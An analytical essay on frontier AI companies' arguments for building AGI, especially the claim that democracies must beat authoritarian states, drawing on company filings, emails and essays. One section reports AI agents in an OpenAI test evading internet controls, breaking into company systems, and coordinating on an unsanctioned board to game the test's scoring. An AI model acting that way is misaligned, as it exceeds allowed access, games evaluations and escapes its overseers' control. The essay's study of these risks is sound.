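# AI companies and the mission of getting democracies to AGI before authoritarian states

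## The claim to be judged and the danger the companies admit

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. People in the field call them frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models. Several of their leaders say publicly that the technology carries a risk of catastrophe, either many millions of deaths or humanity's permanent loss of power over its own future. The companies' older reason for building it anyway is that a careful developer should reach AGI before careless ones do. Since 2024 they have put increasing weight on another reason, that democracies must reach AGI before China and other authoritarian states.

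Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that AI had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that developers needed to slow down. But he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons for not wanting a pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The case for democracies reaching AGI first depends heavily on the third reason, because they would gain very little from being first if nobody could build AGI safely.

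### What they are building, and why control is in doubt

Companies use several names for their goal. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and these abilities partly explain why governments care who has such a system. He allowed that progress might be much slower than he imagines. By June, though, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thought such AI likely if existing trends held for only another year or two. Expert forecasts have also shortened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778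 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade.

The danger peculiar to this technology is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Engineers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so it can learn ways of earning the reward that nobody intended. Researchers call a model "misaligned" when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users want. Misalignment may be a nuisance in a chatbot, but it can do real damage in a system that acts for days on its own with access to other computers.

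AI developers are currently most worried about AI that helps build its successors. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, a model writes code and runs experiments for the next model, the next model does the same work better, and the time between generations shrinks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that this had begun across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He wrote that, left unchecked, the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Part of the problem is that as AI does more of the research, people see less of it directly and rely on AI to inspect the rest.

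### What the builders concede

The most formal admissions are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Anthropic told investors that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

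Some of the less quoted passages in Anthropic's S-1 are more informative. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also noted a warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company acknowledged its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, while capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

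US rules require such disclosures, and a long list of warnings helps protect a company from later lawsuits, so the filing alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. It may also understate their fears. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, while recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, Anthropic relies on the process Amodei singles out as dangerous to stay competitive.

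Voluntary statements are better evidence. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts an exchange that began in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Days later Amodei published his September essay, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed within the day.

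Mok points out that such percentages are subjective and that the people offering them have competitive, financial and political interests. Both points are fair. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction against a record of past extinctions. But the figures are useful whether or not they are accurate, because a company that asks the public to excuse a risk has to justify a risk as large as its own people believe it to be, and here they believe it is high.

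People at other companies share the concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that automated AI research would carry capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control". They said one reason nobody was slowing down was that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to do so alone.

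An example came that same month, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed them to do this. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

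Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a shorter summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. The most common motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked in order to trick it. Other agents sought answers to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure they could share. The investigators only rarely saw signs of a wish to deceive people. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the two had agreed to limit the inquiry to the agents'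 behaviour. The inquiry did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies are adequate, so the public has mostly OpenAI's own account on that question.

OpenAI's staff were able to shut the agents down, so this was not a full loss of control. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, treats loss of control as a matter of degree and places three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale. OpenAI itself called the episode a "warning shot". In September Amodei went further, saying that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His forecast assumes that capabilities grow while alignment stays the same, and the developers' fixes could prove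 it wrong. He had better evidence for refusing to treat the incident as one company's mistake. METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, though Mills adds that the company found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

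### The argument both justifications share

Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out the character and values it wants its model to have, that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in human history and that its own position is "peculiar". Its careful-company justification for building AI anyway is "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The democracies-first justification makes the same argument with authoritarian states as the rivals. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

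The basic argument is the same in both cases: someone will build AGI whether or not we do, and the other builder would be worse, so we are justified in building it despite the risk.

The conclusion follows from those two premises only if our building AGI keeps the worse builder from getting it, makes that builder behave better, or protects people from what that builder does. Otherwise the world has two dangerous projects when it might have had one. An authoritarian state that reaches AGI a year after an American company still has AGI, so anyone making the argument must explain how the extra year helped. The first premise also depends partly on the people who invoke it. Amodei grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a company that builds because AGI is coming anyway may help it come sooner.

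The two versions also differ in what makes the rival worse. A careless company is worse because it is more likely to have an accident, and the careful company is trying to lower the same risk it takes. An authoritarian government is worse mainly because of what it might do with AI that works as intended. Nolan notes that Anthropic, in its filing, raises the prospect of high-tech surveillance states and commits to working with free societies against it. In this version, a developer risks losing control of AI to try to prevent domination by a hostile state. Accepting that trade requires comparing unlike harms, which the careful-company version mostly avoids. The intended beneficiary may also change. In the filing, Anthropic states its legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, a purpose that mentions no country or political system.

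### Building, building fast, and accepting more danger

Fear of an authoritarian lead could be a reason for three quite different things, and public argument tends to run them together.

The claim could be a reason to build AGI at all, which is how Amodei uses it in November to argue against a pause. He insists that what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a developer sets an example on safety that rivals then have to match, "does not mean rushing". He also argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how developers build, so deciding to build leaves most of the moral questions unanswered.

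The mission of getting democracies to AGI first could be a reason to build fast. Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests this view, as does the call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But someone can accept the mission as a reason to build AGI without thinking it requires speed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, then asks in which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead, by how much, and for how long.

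It could also be a reason to accept more danger, for instance by training a stronger model before anyone has found out why the last one misbehaved. This use of the argument needs the strongest justification. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and a thorough safety programme takes six. They can finish it and still be first, so the rival is no reason to skip it. If their lead is two months, they could cite the rival as a reason, but they must still show that losing the lead would be worse than the danger they add by keeping it. A developer that cuts the programme short despite an eight-month lead is racing, because it lets the wish to be first govern its decisions and sacrifices safety when its own stated mission doesn't require it.

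A legislator, director, employee or citizen judging the democracies-first justification therefore first needs to know exactly what the companies claim and which of these three things they want the claim to support. The second question is whether the companies act as if they believe it. The claim also depends on facts about China, chiefly whether it is racing and how far behind it is. If the claim is right about China, the next questions are whether moving faster makes anyone safer, and how the harm of an authoritarian lead compares with the harm of losing control of AI. Even if that comparison favours the companies, a moral objection remains, because most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. If the risk is still worth taking, someone has to be entitled to decide that, and it is not obvious that this should be the company that profits from taking it.

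## The first justification: careful companies ahead of careless ones, 2015 to 2023

Sam Altman made the careful-company argument months before he and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015. On 25 May, he wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made this email and many others public, and The Tech Emails, an online archive, indexes a number of the exhibits. The record is incomplete because litigants release what suits them, but the founders wrote these messages for each other, which makes them better evidence of motive than a public announcement.

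### Someone other than Google

In 2015 the fear was that Google would build AGI first, since it owned DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory. Altman proposed getting there first with a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world, and he promised to support regulation "aggressively". In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the project, and when it was unclear what would be good for the world, "the 5 of us would decide". By November he was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

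Altman's first email did not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave reasons in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In that email, he worried more about who would end up in charge than about an accident. So the careful-company justification was partly an argument about domination from the start, which makes it closer to the later argument about authoritarian states than its name suggests.

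OpenAI said publicly that it would counter concentrated power by spreading the technology widely. Within a month of the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, largely agreed. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication helps anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached, though for the moment sharing was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The safety reasoning was sound, and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted a milder version of it for a magazine that March. Still, the founders were privately planning to withdraw the company's most visible promise soon after making it.

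In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman while the four were negotiating over a for-profit company. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one. They objected that Musk's own terms would let him "become a dictator" if he chose. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that his conduct in the negotiation showed how much absolute control mattered to him. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

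Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board the following February and started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023, according to the timeline OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence.

Sutskever and Brockman had seen a weakness in the argument that the people who use it seldom mention. They distrusted Hassabis because he might hold unchecked power over AGI, but the same concern applies to anyone in his position, including the people who set out to beat him. They wanted a structure that would restrain whoever won.

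### The promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that shifted the concern from a particular builder of AGI to a race in which late-stage development would proceed "without time for adequate safety precautions". The company promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

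Suppose two careful developers are a month apart and both are a year ahead of a careless third. While they compete, the leader can spend only about a month on extra safety work before the second overtakes it. If the second joins the leader, the leader can spend most of a year. Without an arrangement like this, the careful-company argument gives both a reason to keep racing, even though neither set out to stop the other. The Charter's promise offered a way to end such a race, and it fitted OpenAI's statement that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it.

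The commitment was loose. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values, and the clause described its trigger only as "typical". No other developer had promised to do the same, and the clause did not cover a careless developer in the lead, let alone an authoritarian one. OpenAI still presented it as a real constraint. Its draft announcement in March 2019, when it was about to take outside investment, repeated that the company would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* again cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

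OpenAI's current principles omit the Charter's promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest passage to the old clause is under resilience, where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This goes further than the Charter in one way, since it contemplates OpenAI holding back its own work until a safety problem is solved, whoever is ahead. But it is weaker than the Charter's commitment because Altman only expects such periods, names no trigger for them, and does not commit OpenAI to giving up its position to anyone.

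Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. Strictly, OpenAI has not revoked that promise, because its 2018 Charter was still on its website after the new principles appeared. But Altman does not mention the Charter in the new principles, even though he commits in them to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. A director or legislator would be unwise to rely on the Charter's promise to step aside.

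If Amodei's June forecast is right, a rival such as Anthropic is already close to meeting the Charter's two-year condition, provided OpenAI accepts that Anthropic shares its values. The clause mattered little while AGI seemed remote, and OpenAI left it out of its principles at an awkward time, when it might have begun to apply.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), while the fear of a single ruler has persisted. In a blog post from the same month, quoted by Euronews, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring, which is close to what he told Musk in 2015.

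### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and they gave a different reason for building AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) warns that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which "corporations or nations" deploy untrustworthy AI systems, but it doesn't single out a rival that Anthropic had to beat. It argues that somebody careful has to work on the most capable models because safety research requires them. The worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

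This argument supports less than Altman's does, because a company that needs frontier models for research has to stay near the frontier but doesn't have to be first. Anthropic recognised the trade-off and wrote that it must make "every effort" to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. To that end, it generally did not publish work that made models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. If making AI safe proved close to impossible, it would sound the alarm and perhaps push for a halt.

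The "Race to the Top" adds a more ambitious aim, to improve other companies' behaviour. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explained that this is supposed to work mainly through hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he reports, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the press can have a similar effect. Publication works more directly, since rivals can adopt the safety techniques they read about. Detailed accounts of risk also help the public oversee the industry.

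The mechanism is believable, and AI companies do compete hard for a small number of researchers. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily copy. A competitor can publish a safety report to win back a candidate, but it is much less likely to delay its best model for six months, and delay matters most if the danger comes from speed.

The strategy works best for a leading company, but Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This weakens the case for leading, because a company willing to accept somewhat less influence could do some of the same good while speeding up the field less.

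### China in the early arguments

The fear of an authoritarian rival predates 2024. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news report on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this was "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018, and become a government project at some unknown later date. Musk was worried about theft, which is an odd reason to build faster, since a country that steals models gains from every advance made by the company it steals from. In the emails, the founders used China's plan mainly to support a corporate restructuring they already wanted for other reasons, chiefly the cost of computing.

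Altman may have used China to raise money in 2017. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), he told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". The agencies found no evidence of one, and an official called the claim a "sales pitch". The same investigation describes a "countries plan", under which OpenAI would have had world powers, including China and Russia, bid against each other. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes a reply that the talks were about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations". The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed quitting. If these accounts are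 right, people at OpenAI understood very early that rivalry between states could pay for AI development.

In public the tone was different as late as 2023. That June, Altman told a Beijing conference by video link that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher". Zheng, in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, reports that Altman thought China should play a key role in setting safeguards, because a problem as hard as alignment "requires the best minds from around the world".

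Six weeks later, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) gave the US Senate three reasons why someone who feared AI would build it. He argued that the benefits would be profound, that giving the technology up would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values", and that a company at the frontier was well placed to develop protections against powerful AI, since the best ones often involve powerful AI. He did not name China in the written testimony. In November 2026 he made nearly the same case against a pause, but referred to "authoritarian states" instead of "adversaries".

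In this early form of the argument, however, the purpose of a national lead was to give the country time for safety. He said that control of the chip supply would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

It was the senators who brought up China by name. When Josh Hawley asked about banning Chinese components, Amodei said he did not know much about the matter and turned to the danger that someone would steal an American model. The hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also records two scientists who were less worried about Chinese competition. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had visited China's main AGI institutions a month earlier, thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat.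 He said Chinese developers had mostly built inferior copies, though they clearly intended to lead. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wanted safety rules agreed with China "as the first interlocutor". He also warned against letting any one country control superhuman AI, because even a democratic country might not stay democratic.

### Did careful entrants make the field safer?

By 2023, companies had been making this argument for eight years, long enough to compare it with what had happened. OpenAI's founders had set out to beat Google. Some of OpenAI's staff had then left to found Anthropic. Musk, who told Altman in 2022 that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", had started xAI. Each new company promised to be better than the existing developers, all of which kept developing AI.

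There is good evidence, some of it from the companies, that this strategy sped up AI development. In *Core Views*, Anthropic says that members of its founding team worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. They then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. They did this work at OpenAI, a laboratory set up to be the careful one. In July 2017 Sutskever had listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", all of them requirements for winning: the best results every year, about eight times as many chips, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage.

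Zheng wrote that ChatGPT's launch "kick-started an AI frenzy in China". This is a reporter's description, not a measurement. But if it is even roughly right, OpenAI, which was founded to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, stirred up competition in the country that American developers now cite as a reason not to stop. Anthropic did not start the frenzy, but holding back a comparable model months earlier did not prevent it, and Anthropic joined in once others had gone first.

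None of this shows how fast AI would have moved without the newcomers. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that the Google Brain laboratory already had around 100,000 AI chips, when OpenAI had 600. Someone else would probably have found the scaling laws before long. OpenAI existed to beat Google, but Andrej Karpathy, then running AI at Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI's open research might be "making things worse", because a richer rival could copy any advance and apply it at greater scale.

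Safety practices spread too. Anthropic did early work on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its dangerous behaviour. Amodei told the Senate that red teaming was prominent in the voluntary commitments seven leading companies made in July 2023. Anthropic was also piloting a way for laboratories to warn each other of risks they found. It published its planned safety commitments in September 2023 and OpenAI published its own that December, though this does not prove that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. Practices can also lose much of their value as they spread. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called the July commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He also recalled hearing from Amodei that one company had used graduate students for biological-risk tests on which Anthropic had spent months with leading specialists.

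Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that spread widely, illustrates the difficulty. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models better behaved and also better products, and Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate over whether it "really" was safety research. The company reasonably answers that later safety methods depended on it. But market pressure will tend to favour safety work that sells, which also brings in money for the next model.

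Amodei replies that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" despite many mistakes, and that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI defends itself with what it calls iterative deployment. Altman argues that society has to encounter each level of AI in turn and learn to live with it, which is impossible while the models stay in a laboratory. Both replies have some force, but they come from the people whose record is in question. Amodei's central claim, that his company has made the whole industry less dangerous than it would otherwise be, also depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

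OpenAI proposed a more practical test in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. The results look poor by that measure, since Anthropic still warned in its 2026 filing that safety measures might fall behind. Amodei never claimed that setting an example would be enough. In 2023 he asked senators to require safety tests before release, and in November 2026, with AI moving much faster, he asked for legislation that included speed limits.

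## The second justification: democracies ahead of authoritarian states, 2024 to 2026

Three widely read texts in 2024 argued that authoritarian states, above all China, must not reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the earliest, *Situational Awareness*, in June. He argued that AI would give whoever mastered it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to dominate every rival. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realise this, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts his argument as part of a longer history. It draws on *When the chips are down* (April 2026), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how the technology industry has used the idea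 of a race with China.

In July, thirteen months after urging global cooperation at the Beijing conference, Altman wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in Ma (2024), *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. He feared that authoritarian governments, if they led in AI, would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he called for better protection of models against theft, far more data centres and power stations, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set global norms.

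Altman named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model for such an institution. The Soviet Union was a founding member, and the agency gave hostile states some common rules without either side having to win. Altman was therefore describing a third option, although he had ruled one out in the same article.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do. He expected the technology itself to improve health and living standards, but saw no strong reason to expect it to do the same for democracy and peace. People had hoped that free trade would liberalise China, which he said "very much didn't happen" (quoted in Corr, 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*), and he thought the internet had probably helped autocrats. He concluded that democracies would have to secure a good political outcome deliberately, by being ahead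 when powerful AI arrived.

Google joined in February 2025 with a post, signed by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, that said democracies should lead in AI development. It also withdrew its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI began exporting what it calls "democratic AI" that May. Anthropic published a full strategy in May 2026, and Zuckerberg devoted a section of a long essay to American leadership that August. All of them name authoritarian rivals, but they have proposed two quite different ways of beating those rivals.

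### The entente

Amodei's version is the "entente", a name he credits to a draft from RAND, an American think tank. It has four steps. First, a coalition of democracies controls the supply chain for AI and denies its adversaries advanced chips and the machines that make them. Second, it scales up its AI quickly and turns this lead into military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. Third, it shares the benefits of AI, the carrot, with any country that supports its strategy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Fourth, as more of the world joins, the remaining adversaries become isolated until their best option is to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

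Each step depends on the one before. If chip controls don't hold a rival back, the coalition gets no lead. If the lead is short, other countries can soon get similar benefits from the rival, perhaps more cheaply, and the coalition's own offer loses its appeal.

The last step is the hardest to believe, because a government that gave up competing in AI would be trusting its security to a coalition with a superior army and a declared aim of promoting democracy. Corr thinks the strategy is excellent, but his version of it gives Beijing reasons to refuse. He would make the benefits conditional on China ending its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours. He then expects AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens can build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. China's leaders could foresee that accepting medicines and growth now would lead to their removal later, so they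 would have good reason to refuse the offer and work harder on their own AI.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled markets with a strong and cheaply trained model, and Amodei responded with an essay on export controls. According to the extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". He thought AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In the longer passage in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he argued that if China couldn't get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he thought it possible that they could turn a temporary lead into a lasting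 one.

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic developed the strategy into a programme for government. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability released in the United States in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models trail by a few months, but Beijing puts them to use faster than its rivals do and sells cheap, "good enough" data centres across much of the developing world.

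To reach the first future, Anthropic asks Washington for three things:

- Close the gaps in export controls. Chinese developers get American chips by smuggling them or by using them remotely in foreign data centres, and they can still obtain some chipmaking equipment and servicing.
- Stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it wants Congress to make clear that such attacks are illegal.
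- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

The third request brings the entente closer to OpenAI's approach. The grand bargain of 2024 has also become more modest. In the good scenario, the United States gains leverage to encourage Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade, but nobody expects China to stop competing. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead foresees "an ongoing contest for advantage". That is probably more realistic, but it could justify accepting extra danger for as long as the contest lasts, rather than only until somebody reaches AGI.

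Anthropic argues in the paper that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that a wide lead would ease both problems. It also supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety, though it expects them to go best when America is well ahead. But neither of the paper's scenarios includes anyone losing control of an AI system or a democratic government misusing one, so a legislator who took them as the only possible futures would conclude that falling behind is the only risk.

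In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist and AI safety campaigner Tegmark argues that the strategy would damage American national security, regardless of its ethics. He reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks the strategy for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and finds it alarming that Amodei would hand such power to the American military under its current commander-in-chief.

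Amodei has a partial answer to the second criticism. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence but never for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. In his June 2026 essay, he also proposed requiring fully autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, since a drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. These limits would make it safer to trust the coalition's members with the lead, but they would have to be in place before the lead exists, because a government with overwhelming superiority has much less reason to accept them. Yet Anthropic's *2028* doesn't include limits on domestic surveillance among its three requests, or explain what should happen if a leading member stops behaving like a democracy.

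### Democratic AI

Altman's version relies more on spreading AI than on withholding it. OpenAI (2025) turned this approach into a programme, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. A partner country helps pay for a data centre on its own territory, gets a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, and sets up a fund for local start-ups with OpenAI. The country also invests in Stargate, the network of data centres that OpenAI is building with Oracle and SoftBank. The US government has a say throughout because it controls the export of the technology. OpenAI aimed for ten such projects in the first phase. It later put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of the programme. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* adds education, cybersecurity and disaster relief to what the programme offers.

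Altman explained the strategy to a Senate committee the day after the launch. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, quotes him as wanting "the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications. A country that has built its clinics, schools and start-ups on one supplier's systems will find it expensive to switch, so the first supplier has an advantage. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* reports that Altman has also argued that exporting a technology also exports values, which would make each sale a small gain for democracy.

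In this version, the aim is to reach customers before China does. The supplier needs a model that is good, affordable and available, but it may not need the world's most powerful one. Anthropic concedes this in its second scenario, where China wins markets with second-rate models. Judged by that aim, democratic AI gives less support than the entente to the claim that democracies must reach AGI first, and hardly any to taking risks to get there.

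OpenAI counts AI as democratic if its development and use protect and embody "long-standing democratic principles". It gives three examples: people are free to choose how they work with and direct AI, governments are prevented from using it to amass control, and a free market ensures competition. The examples don't include elections or any right of the public to decide what a model may do.

OpenAI's practice doesn't fit the word "democratic" if the word refers to who controls the system. In a later statement on security for the programme, OpenAI says that it must approve everyone with access to its models and that it reviews the risks before each new deployment. There are good security reasons for this, but it means that voters in a partner country have no direct control over the system they help to pay for. OpenAI mentions "future directions for global democratic input", which effectively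 admits that such input doesn't exist yet.

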